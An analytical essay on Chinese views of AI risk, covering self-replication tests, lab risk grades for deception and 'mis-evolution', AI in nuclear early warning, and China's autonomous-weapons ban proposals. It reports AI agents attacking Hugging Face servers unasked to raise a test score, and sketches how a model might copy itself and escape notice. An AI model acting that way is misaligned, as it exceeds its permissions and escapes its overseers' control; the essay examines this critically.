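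The Fudan team reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. More capable models generally did better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models, o3-mini and Gemini, on related tasks and found minimal risk. The Fudan team says it followed the same evaluation protocol. The results could still differ because the teams tested different models, or because they used different software to let the models act on a computer. Better software can make the same model more capable.

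The Beijing signatories had prohibited the ability to self-replicate. If the Fudan results are right, two widely available models had that ability within nine months. Both were smaller and weaker than the leading models of the time, so a register based only on computing power could easily have missed them. This is a good reason to base registration on capability as well, as the signatories proposed.

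But the tests show only that a system can copy itself under the conditions the researchers provided. To find out whether a model is inclined to copy itself, researchers would have to give it some other task and see whether it copies itself unprompted. The count of 11 includes every system that succeeded at least once, regardless of how often it did.

A real escape would be harder still, because the model would have to obtain its own parameters, find another computer with enough expensive chips, keep it running and avoid notice. Anyone can download the parameters of Llama and Qwen, so getting them is trivial, but an extra copy of either also changes little. A closed model would have to steal its parameters from its developer's protected servers. The Fudan team warned in its first paper that copies could seize more computers, "form an AI species" and collude against people. The tests support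 the claim that models can copy themselves, but the rest is a prediction.

### The Shanghai laboratory's grades

The Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a calmer conclusion in July 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. It rated the models green, yellow (an early warning) or red (intolerable) in each area, and none was red in any. For self-replication and deception, most models were green, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were yellow. All models were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research.

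Two research groups in the same city had therefore tested for self-replication within months of each other, and only one thought that models had crossed a red line. They disagreed partly because Fudan's team treated the ability itself as the line, while the laboratory's method also considers where people deploy a model and where the threat comes from. Under that method, a model that can copy itself might still be tolerable in a setting where it has little opportunity to do so. This gives a more realistic picture of present danger, but the grade can go out of date as soon as someone connects the same model to new tools.

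The laboratory took up a version of this problem in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which it updated in February. The paper covers five areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion, and sets harder scenarios for cyberattacks. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. For example, an agent that handles refunds might save a note that skipping a check makes customers happier, and then skip it every time. This change happens without retraining, so a test run before the agent was deployed would not have caught it. The laboratory also proposes and tests ways to reduce the risks.

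The 2025 grades for cyberattacks are now badly out of date. The Hugging Face attack a year later also provided a kind of evidence that Fudan's tests could not, because OpenAI's agents took actions on real servers that nobody had asked for. They were only trying to raise a test score, so an escape evidently does not require a model that tries to preserve or copy itself.

Models have also improved at general software work, completing hour-long tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute. An escaping model would need similar skills, though these tasks do not test escape itself.

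Concordia AI runs a platform that scores models for risk. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest loss-of-control score rose by 50 percent in a year, a larger rise than for cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. Because this measure tracks only the highest-scoring model, a single risky release can raise it. In May 2026 the group reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its *AI Safety in China*. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold, but the figures may not be directly comparable because it had launched a new version of the platform in July.

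These scores are a poor guide to which company will have the next accident. The same ten-point analysis rated OpenAI's GPT models as consistently low-risk in every area, but OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face during a test. In fairness to Concordia, OpenAI had switched off some of the safety limits for that test.

### General-purpose AI and weapons

Zeng connects the two kinds of AI more directly than most of his colleagues. In his Security Council briefing, he discussed weapons and human extinction together, and said that people should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. He also called for "sufficient, effective and responsible" human control of every AI-enabled weapon, without overloading the operator. This standard is more demanding than the ministries' usual phrase. An operator with a third of a second to approve each drone strike would formally be in control,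 but that control would not meet Zeng's standard.

He would keep today's AI out of such decisions, and out of diplomatic negotiations, because it does not understand anything. He fears that superintelligence, by contrast, will understand a great deal and have no reason to care about people. Keeping a person in charge addresses the first problem fairly well, but a superintelligent system might be able to manipulate that person.

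The dialogue statements mostly leave out military AI. The Beijing red lines prohibit AI from helping to design weapons of mass destruction but do not mention autonomous weapons or nuclear command. But the red line on cyberattacks has no exception for armed forces, so read literally, it would prohibit a military cyberweapon that chose its own targets and did serious damage. Neither China nor the United States is likely to interpret it that way.

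Zeng also led a broader report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University for the World Internet Conference, an event that China's internet regulator organises. About 40 experts contributed. According to Concordia AI, they warn that advanced AI threatens strategic stability "and even human survival". Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a reason to strike first.

In their paper on red lines, though, Zeng and colleagues consider only catastrophes that AI causes directly. They exclude the case of a country that launches a preventive nuclear strike because it fears its rivals' progress in AI, since the AI itself does nothing. They also exclude the case of a man who takes an AI's neutral analysis as approval for a plan to destroy humanity. By the same reasoning, they would have to exclude the case of a general who starts a war after misreading his software's advice. This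 limit keeps the paper manageable, but it leaves out some of the ways AI could bring about a nuclear war while remaining under human control.

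## Nuclear specialists on false alarms and exposed missiles

China's nuclear specialists write a lot about how AI could help cause a nuclear war even while people remain formally in charge. They fear that AI in warning and decision systems could mislead a government into launching its missiles by mistake. They also fear that American AI could find China's missiles, so that too few would survive an attack to strike back. Better AI could ease the first fear but worsen the second, because a more accurate sensor is less likely to mistake a satellite launch for an attack and more likely to spot a missile launcher under trees.

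### Which fear gets more attention

Most of the evidence suggests that nuclear specialists pay more attention to exposed missiles than to false alarms. On 23 November 2026, the New York Times published an investigation by correspondent Chris Buckley, who reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. The studies were recent and came from military and civilian researchers. Many of them worry that AI will let American forces detect, track and attack nuclear weapons faster and more precisely, and that China will lag in using it, according to 聯合新聞網's Taiwanese summary, *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*.

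Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that these risks carry considerable weight in China's strategic thinking. He said China has to assess whether the United States might, in an extreme case, rely on AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's ability to retaliate. The review also found a fear of mistakes. Two Chinese military institutes warned in a 2026 study that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

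The Times review, a journalist's reading of 100 studies, is good evidence of what worries Chinese researchers but weaker evidence of how common each worry is. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) adds that the review does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing. The review is separate from the study of PLA journals that RAND published in March.

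A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found that the writers mainly wanted to prevent false negatives, in which a system misses a real attack. American military analysts had different priorities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The same article describes the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA text on doctrine, which calls for rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert but says very little about false alarms. This priority is understandable for a country with a small arsenal, since a single missed attack could destroy most of its missiles.

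Jingdong Yuan, who co-wrote the 2023 survey of Chinese nuclear writing, reached a similar conclusion in *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026). He writes that Chinese analysts consider a shift in the balance between attack and defence one of AI's most destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence. He also found that they are generally confident deterrence will hold, partly because present uses of AI are limited and partly because nuclear states work hard to protect their forces.

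### How AI could mislead a government

PLA engineers are short of combat data, and data for nuclear warning is even scarcer because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. One Chinese writer warns that the lack of good data could make a model's output unreliable and lead to failures in nuclear systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*. Yuan also lists insufficient and biased data as a cause of wrong assessments, drawing partly on a 2022 article by Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University.

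Black-box models are a problem for nuclear leaders as well as field commanders. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, who argues that opaque nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make leaders doubt their systems in an emergency.

A government also cannot see why its opponent's system made a recommendation. For example, American software might advise moving bombers to other airfields as a routine precaution. Chinese analysts who have studied American generals for years could probably guess what the generals meant by such an order, but would find it much harder to guess what the software had responded to. They might mistake the precaution for preparation to attack.

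An enemy could also corrupt the information on purpose. According to the Jamestown Foundation's survey of Chinese views, a 2021 article in PLA Daily discussed how an adversary who knows the way a model weighs evidence could mislead it by revealing some activities and hiding others. Other Chinese writers worry that deepfakes of political or military leaders could reach a foreign intelligence agency. The forger would not have to work for either government, and some analysts fear that terrorists could use AI-assisted intrusions to set nuclear powers against each other.

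Cyberattacks could cause a launch even without planting a false warning. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology have written that AI could speed up attacks that paralyse nuclear systems. A government that saw its command network failing would have little time to find out who was responsible, and it might fire while it still could. The pressure to fire would be greatest under a launch-on-warning policy, which means retaliating after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead explodes.

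Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Yuan found that Chinese analysts have fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command and emphasise human intervention. This is somewhat reassuring, but a commander in a crisis faces different pressures from an academic. Distrusting the AI does not settle what he should do, because he may lose the missiles if he dismisses a true warning.

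The best-known figure from the Times investigation comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote that the United States could shorten its decisions from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by putting AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision systems. The figure describes a scenario and was not measured on an American system. Their worry is still understandable, because China might have to respond to a much faster opponent.

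Some Chinese experts hope that AI will have the opposite effect. In the writings that the Jamestown Foundation surveyed, they suggest it could sort through warning data, separate real warnings from false ones and give leaders more time. According to Saalman, Zhang Dongdong also expects AI to make early warning more reliable and to help check compliance with arms control agreements. In a 2018 report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua suggest that better reconnaissance could give governments that lack trust in each other credible information about one another.

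Both views could be right about the technology. If software saves ten minutes of analysis, a government can use that time to check the result, or it can act sooner. A government that feared losing its missiles would be more inclined to act sooner.

### Why an accurate detector could mostly raise false alarms

Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system could be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose there is one real attack in a century, and a system examines 1,000 suspicious signals a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests and reflections of sunlight. It detects 99.9 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless signals. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any country's system.

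Over a century, the system examines 100,000 signals. It almost certainly catches the one real attack, but it also flags about 100 of the 99,999 harmless signals. Only about one alarm in 101 is real, so a commander who sees an alarm should put the chance of an attack at roughly 1 percent, even though the system classifies 99.9 percent of signals correctly.

The table shows how the result changes with the design of the system.

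| Design | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | About 100 | About 1% |
| Flags 0.01% of harmless signals | About 10 | About 9% |
| More sensitive, and flags 1% of harmless signals | About 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| Two such systems with independent errors must agree | About 0.1 | About 91% |

The preference for avoiding false negatives could lead to the third design. Engineers can usually make a detector miss fewer attacks by lowering how much evidence it needs, but it then raises more false alarms. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI may increase the risks of both kinds of error, so a government cannot assume that buying AI will remove this trade-off.

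Requiring two warning systems to agree greatly reduces false alarms, but only if the systems make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same simulated attacks, the same unusual satellite launch might trigger a false alarm in both. Confirmation may also take time. An infrared satellite can detect a missile's exhaust soon after launch, but a ground radar near the target can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, which can take many minutes. A government that had to decide in 90 seconds would have to do so without the radar.

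An alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis than in ordinary times, because an attack is more likely. If one signal in every 1,000 were a real attack, an alarm from the original system would be right about half the time. But a leader who launched on such an alarm would still have about an even chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### How American AI could expose the missiles

The feared attack on China's missiles has several steps, and AI might help the United States with each. Suppose a truck carrying a missile leaves a tunnel. Software that searches satellite images detects the truck, and other sensors track it along a road. Planning software estimates where it will be when a weapon could arrive, and a precision weapon hits it. Missile defences then try to stop any missiles that China still manages to launch. No step has to work perfectly if the next can deal with what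 it missed.

Luo Yi made an early version of the argument in a 2019 article in *World Affairs*, a Chinese magazine. Yuan cites him among the analysts concerned that autonomous weapons will get better at finding, tracking and targeting nuclear forces. They expect this to weaken second-strike capability, reduce the time available for decisions and encourage attacks on command systems.

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) applied the argument to the United States and China in *Global Review*, a Chinese journal. As Yuan reports it, American surveillance using AI could find China's nuclear launch facilities on land and at sea and expose them to long-range conventional or nuclear strikes. AI could also improve missile defence through more accurate warning. The two effects compound each other, because a defence unable to stop hundreds of missiles might stop the few left after such strikes.

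Chinese specialists closely follow foreign work on early warning, nuclear command and more autonomous missile launchers. Yuan describes this attention, citing Yang Nan's 2025 article in *Contemporary International Relations* on the American AI arms posture. The Times also found that China's missile force watches US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces and has said it wants to use AI to improve its decisions.

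The threat seems more credible to the Chinese because America might use conventional weapons. A president might hesitate to start a nuclear war but be more willing to order a conventional strike that had the same effect on China's missiles. Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University wrote in 2018 that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. The PLA Daily article from 2021 raised the same worry about drone swarms, which might get through air defences and destroy launchers, command posts and warning sensors. The attacker would then have what the article called "unilaterally assured destruction", according to the Jamestown Foundation.

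Chen and Zhu also argue, in Saalman's summary, that AI could cause trouble just by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even if it didn't make a disarming attack certain. If Chinese leaders thought their missiles might not survive, they would feel more pressure to strike first or to build more dangerous weapons. The resulting arms race could lead governments to deploy AI systems before they were safe, which is one way the second fear could bring about the first.

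### What a few minutes are worth to a mobile launcher

A mobile missile launcher survives an attack by moving before the weapon arrives. Suppose a launcher drives away at 40 km/h in an unknown direction after a satellite photographs it. After 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was photographed, an area of about 1,257 square km. After three minutes, it could be anywhere within 2 km, an area of about 13 square km. Cutting the delay by a factor of ten shrinks the area by a factor of 100, because the area depends on the square of the distance.

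If each weapon could destroy any launcher within 2 km of its target, an attacker would need one weapon to cover the smaller circle and at least 100 to cover the larger one. That might make it practical to attack the smaller area, but 100 weapons would be far too expensive a way to destroy a single launcher.

The scenario from the Academy of Military Sciences fits this calculation well. While a government spent 15 minutes deciding, the launcher could drive 10 km and be anywhere within about 314 square km. In 90 seconds, it could drive only 1 km and be anywhere within about 3 square km.

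But deciding is only part of the delay, because a missile fired from the United States takes roughly half an hour to reach China, and AI does not make it fly much faster. To strike within three minutes, an attacker would need weapons already nearby, such as armed drones or aircraft. An attacker firing from farther away would have to keep the launcher in view and correct the weapon's course in flight, which is much harder than taking one good photograph.

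The circles are also simplifications. A launcher mostly keeps to roads, so there are fewer places to look than the full circle suggests. But it may reach a tunnel within three minutes, and an attacker who lost sight of it there would not know when or where it would come out. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears AI could let the United States strike quickly whenever a weapon left its hiding place or started to move.

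### What still protects the missiles

Finding one launcher is much easier than destroying an entire arsenal before any of it can fire. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. In an analysis that Fakti.bg published in Bulgarian, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argue that even the best AI may struggle to find a launcher under a bridge or separate a submarine's sound from the ocean's background noise. The attacker would also have to coordinate strikes on hundreds of targets at once, with no room for error.

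They expect the defender to adapt too, and Chinese writers have proposed several ways to do so. Chen and Zhu suggest attacking the enemy's sensors, using AI to generate misleading inputs, and deceiving the enemy about where the missiles are. A cheap inflatable launcher might be enough for this kind of deception. If it looked real from above, the attacker would have to use a weapon on it or risk leaving a real missile intact.

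Chen and Zhu warn that deception and attacks on sensors could themselves lead to accidental escalation and make strategic decisions harder to judge correctly. For example, if China blinded an American satellite to hide its launchers, Washington might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

Hardening protects a missile even after the enemy has found it. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. AI adds little to the search for them because they do not move, but an attacker still has to destroy each one. An attacker that assigned two nuclear warheads to every silo, to be fairly sure of success, would need about 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States deploys. Some Chinese experts doubt that drones could destroy the silos instead, because conventional explosives are not very effective against reinforced silos and drones have a shorter range than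 ballistic missiles.

The same sceptics argue that geography protects the mobile forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A drone has to search mountains and remote areas for launchers that may be in caves. Its range and endurance limit how long it can search, however good its software is.

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find, but China can rely on its own less than America can. The Jamestown Foundation counts six Chinese submarines armed with nuclear ballistic missiles, against 14 American ones. Chinese analysts say cheap underwater drones could wait at narrow passages and follow submarines that pass through. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing says researchers study this threat because China has fewer such submarines than other nuclear powers, and its boats perform worse. Others dismiss the idea, arguing that nobody could deploy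 enough drones to cover so much sea.

China tested a submarine missile on 6 July 2026. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) identifies it as probably a JL-2 and says it flew more than 7,200 km. That range covers Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but a submarine carrying the JL-2 would have to sail further out to threaten the continental United States, possibly through passages where an enemy could be waiting. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced its deployed JL-2s with longer-range JL-3s, which should let the submarines stay closer to China.

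Another way to avoid losing a missile is to fire it before the attack arrives. The US Department of Defense believes that China is building satellites and radars that would let it do this. Launching early would solve much of the problem of exposed launchers, but it would make every false alarm more dangerous. If missiles can survive an attack, the government has time to find out whether the alarm was real before firing them.

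The choice would be even harder if the United States attacked conventional forces that shared bases or command networks with nuclear ones. In a war over Taiwan, for example, American officers might destroy a command post to stop conventional missile strikes without knowing that it also served nuclear units. Yuan warns that a government attacked this way could mistake the strike for an attempt to disarm it and feel it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

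### Why human control is easier to accept than arms limits

Human control of launch decisions does not address the second fear. An American president could use AI to find every Chinese launcher, review the results carefully, and personally order an attack. This would comply with the rule Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed in 2024, that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China can therefore support the rule without believing that it makes Chinese missiles safer.

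An arms limit could make the problem worse. Suppose China wanted 60 warheads to survive a first strike. If the attack would destroy 90 percent of its arsenal, China would need 600 warheads, close to the 620 that the Federation of American Scientists estimates it has. If AI raised the losses to 95 percent, it would need 1,200, and at 98 percent it would need 3,000. This assumes that new warheads would be as vulnerable as the old ones, though better hiding places could make them less so. But a government that does not know how good American AI will be in ten years cannot easily tell which limit would be safe. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, The Times also reported that the fear could make China less open to limits on its arsenal, which is much smaller than America's or Russia's.

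Checking compliance is another difficulty. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains that China long had too few weapons to be confident that any would survive an attack, so it relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping others unsure how many it had. Inspectors would reduce that uncertainty. They might also learn what the launchers look like, how often they move and where they park, which would help an AI model find them.

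Fear of American AI cannot fully explain China's reluctance. Xi began expanding the nuclear forces about ten years ago, before the recent advances in AI, to make sure that enough missiles would survive an attack. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gave a political reason in 2024, writing that Chinese officials increasingly wanted the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before they took on nuclear issues. If he is right, an American promise not to use AI against China's missiles might not be enough to persuade Beijing to negotiate. Beijing would also have no obvious way to verify the promise.

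## Which autonomous weapons China would ban

Besides asking for human control of conventional weapons, China has told other governments which autonomous ones it would ban. The ban would apply only to weapons with all five of these characteristics: they are lethal, work without any human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that nobody expected. There is little sign that any army wants such a weapon.

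### The five characteristics

China set out the characteristics in a paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, quoted them that month in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Four years later China repeated them almost unchanged in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

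1. Lethality. The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy. No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination. Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution. It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

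In 2018 China used this list to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked even one of the characteristics fell outside the talks. In 2022 it used the list to define only "unacceptable" systems, which governments should prohibit, and added a category of "acceptable" systems, which they should regulate. Weapons outside the ban could now face some rules.

China would accept highly autonomous weapons as long as they are "always under human control", meaning that people can suspend them at any time. The 2021 position paper was weaker, asking only for efforts to make suspension possible. The weapons must also comply with the basic rules of war, which means telling soldiers from civilians, avoiding civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and taking precautions. China would still let each government choose its own measures, and it mentions workshops and case studies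 but not inspections.

The banned weapon closely resembles the runaway machine that Chinese officials warn about. According to Kania, China also wrote in 2018 that interaction between people and machines helps prevent indiscriminate killing "caused by breakaway from human control". The ban would not address cases where officers approve strikes faster than they can check them, because a person still controls the weapon.

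### A munition that picks its own target

The loitering munition that searches a valley for two hours and attacks any radar it detects might have a radio link that lets its operator call it back. The table shows how the five tests apply to that version and to three more dangerous ones.

| Characteristic | Operator can recall it | No radio link | No radio link, and it attacks anything that moves | The same, and it teaches itself new ways to attack |
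|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution beyond expectations | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the ban apply? | No | No | No | Yes |

The first version meets only the lethality test. It chooses which radar to destroy without human confirmation, but none of the five tests depends on who picks the target. The munition would fall outside the ban even if its operator never looked at his screen, because he could have stopped it. China does not discuss what happens if the enemy jams the radio link ten minutes after launch.

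China asks governments to sort autonomous weapons into two categories, unacceptable and acceptable, but the second version fits neither definition. It is not unacceptable, because it attacks only radars and does not learn, yet it does not qualify as acceptable because nobody can suspend it. Plenty of other weapons could also fit neither definition, since many missiles already in service find their own way to a target after launch without human control.

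China's 2022 paper proposes a ban on systems with "all of the five characteristics", which suggests that a weapon must have every one of them to be banned. The preceding paragraph introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to", which could be read to mean that the five are only examples, but that reading is hard to reconcile with "all". If the words mean that there are further conditions, the ban is narrower still. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University also concludes that a weapon must meet all five conditions in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), and writes that China kept this threshold through the 2025 sessions of the expert group.

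Other definitions cover even the first version. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The American military uses a similar definition, as does the PLA's 2011 dictionary, which defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This munition would therefore count as an AI weapon under the PLA's definition, but China's diplomats would leave it out of the ban.

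The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons broadly but would ban only some of them. Under its proposals, a predictable munition that seeks out radars would face limits on its use but could remain legal. The Red Cross would ban the munition if it targeted soldiers instead, whereas China would ban neither version.

### Why critics call the ban empty

Kania made the best-known version of the criticism in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), arguing that the definition was convoluted enough to exclude the weapons that most armies, including the PLA, were developing. No army seemed interested in a weapon that its operators could never stop, since plans change and friendly troops move. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already violate the law of armed conflict. If a weapon keeps learning in battle, the enemy could teach it the wrong things. Armies therefore have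 reason to avoid each of these characteristics, and China would ban only weapons that combine them all.

Designers could also easily get around the ban. Kania pointed out that a weapon would fall outside the definition if it had a function for shutting it down after a malfunction. The test of evolution is even vaguer, since it depends on what people expected, and a designer can always claim to have expected whatever the weapon learned. China partly concedes this in the 2022 paper, where it encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution.

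Mako is more concerned with the weapons the ban leaves out. A munition with a recall button may still mistake a civilian weather radar for a military one, or fail to notice the village next to its target. Such a mistake makes it harder to say which person is responsible. International law already requires China to review the legality of new weapons, but Mako finds that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it does so, and outsiders mostly have to take each government's word that a weapon is under control.

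In 2018 China's delegation told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Under such a ban, a government could have stockpiled these weapons and would have broken the rule only by using them in a war. On the day the delegation announced its support, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

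It is unclear whether China still wants to ban only the use of autonomous weapons. In 2022 it wrote of prohibiting "such weapons systems" and asked governments to restrain their research and development. But it offered as a model the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a 1995 addition to the same convention, which prohibits using and transferring the lasers but not developing them.

A more basic problem is that banning weapons designed without an off switch would not make the switches on other weapons work. Nobody sets out to build a weapon that will escape control, so the weapon most likely to do so is one that its makers thought they could stop, but whose switch fails or whose radio link the enemy jams. Preventing such failures would fall to the rules for acceptable weapons, which China leaves to each government.

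### The case for a narrow ban

China's main argument, made in the 2022 paper, is that broadening the talks will raise more concerns and disagreements and make any outcome harder to reach. China adds that the convention was never meant to ban all conventional weapons. It concludes that governments should first agree on the worst kind of weapon.

China argues that a general ban on autonomous weapons could weaken countries' legitimate defences for no humanitarian benefit, and this argument is stronger than critics tend to admit. China divides an attack into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and says a machine can perform some of these steps without causing indiscriminate harm. Some warships have a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The crew may have only seconds to respond, so they let the gun choose which missiles to shoot. A ban on every weapon that picks its own target would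 include this gun. China asks negotiators to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people, which seems a sensible way to avoid banning such defences.

The blinding laser protocol shows that a narrow ban can be worth having. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but lets armies use lasers to measure distance or guide bombs. Governments could accept it because they gave up little. Banning a weapon before anyone wants it also makes some sense, since an army that already owns it will have reasons to object. The fifth characteristic looks less fanciful than it did in 2018, now that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has studied "mis-evolution" in software agents.

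The comparison with blinding lasers is limited, though. A company could build such a laser and an army could use it, so the ban ruled out a practical weapon. It is much less clear who would build a lethal machine with all five of the characteristics China lists.

China's narrow approach has not produced an agreement either. At the April 2018 session, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiating new law on these weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2026, Russia still saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions. A narrow ban is meant to win over powerful states that would refuse a wide one, but so far it has not. However, governments have never negotiated on China's text, so nobody knows what the holdouts would do if it were the only proposal left.

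Kania suspected that China was practising "legal warfare", which means using law to constrain rivals while avoiding the same constraints. A ban campaign puts more pressure on democracies, whose voters may care about it. She also thought that the PLA was unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders prize central control. These explanations are compatible with sincere concern, since China may dislike the weapon and also have noticed that it would lose nothing by banning it.

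### Support that comes and goes

*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, calls China's position strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for rules. China's record fits this description. In December 2016, China supported a binding protocol to fill what it called a "legal gap". It left that support out of its April 2018 paper, but days later its delegation said it wanted to negotiate and conclude such a protocol. Kania reports that in October 2019 China told a UN General Assembly debate that a binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons was necessary.

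China has since made its support conditional. In October 2025 it said that it "supports the negotiation of an international legally binding instrument when the conditions are mature", in the foreign ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). China wants governments to agree first on how to characterise the weapons and on what the rules would cover. Governments usually settle definitions by negotiating, so although it is reasonable to want a definition before a treaty, a country that insists on one before negotiating can postpone the negotiation indefinitely.

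A week later, on 6 November 2025, a committee of the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for urgent work towards a binding instrument, with 156 states in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute.

Later that month, the convention's members held their annual meeting in Geneva. It lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. China instead gave its views in a *Working paper* (2025) dated 27 November. Much of it concerns landmines and China's services to the convention. In the paragraph on military AI, China calls the convention the most appropriate forum and welcomes further discussion by the expert group. It does not mention the five characteristics, the two categories, human control or a binding instrument. It cites its earlier papers on military AI and on ethics,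 but not the one from 2022. These omissions are probably not a retreat, since the paper covers the whole convention, but it offered the other delegations nothing new.

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly called for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). China was not among the five, so it either voted in favour, abstained as it had the year before, or did not vote. A vote in favour would have been a clear change.

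Outside the UN, China also declined to sign the declaration on military AI at A Coruña that year.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, completing its three-year mandate. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the results the following week to a committee preparing for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the agreed elements include a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. The group did not decide whether any future instrument would be binding.

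Countries made concessions to reach agreement. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the US position had hardened over six months and that the United States now preferred something closer to guidelines, with support from Russia, India and Turkey. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

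The report matters for China's position because it partly meets the condition that China set in 2025. Governments now had the shared characterisation they had wanted for a decade, and China had agreed to it. They had still not settled what the rules should cover. China could have said that conditions were now at least half mature.

China took a more cautious line at the preparatory meeting. On the first day, its delegate said that China favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the United Nations transcript. When the committee turned to autonomous weapons, he welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. Austria, New Zealand and Sri Lanka all asked for negotiations on a treaty, but he did not.

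China was still noticeably more open than Russia to new rules. Russia's delegate said that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. In 2022 China also wanted countries to choose their own measures for acceptable weapons, but it would add a ban on unacceptable ones.

### The Review Conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

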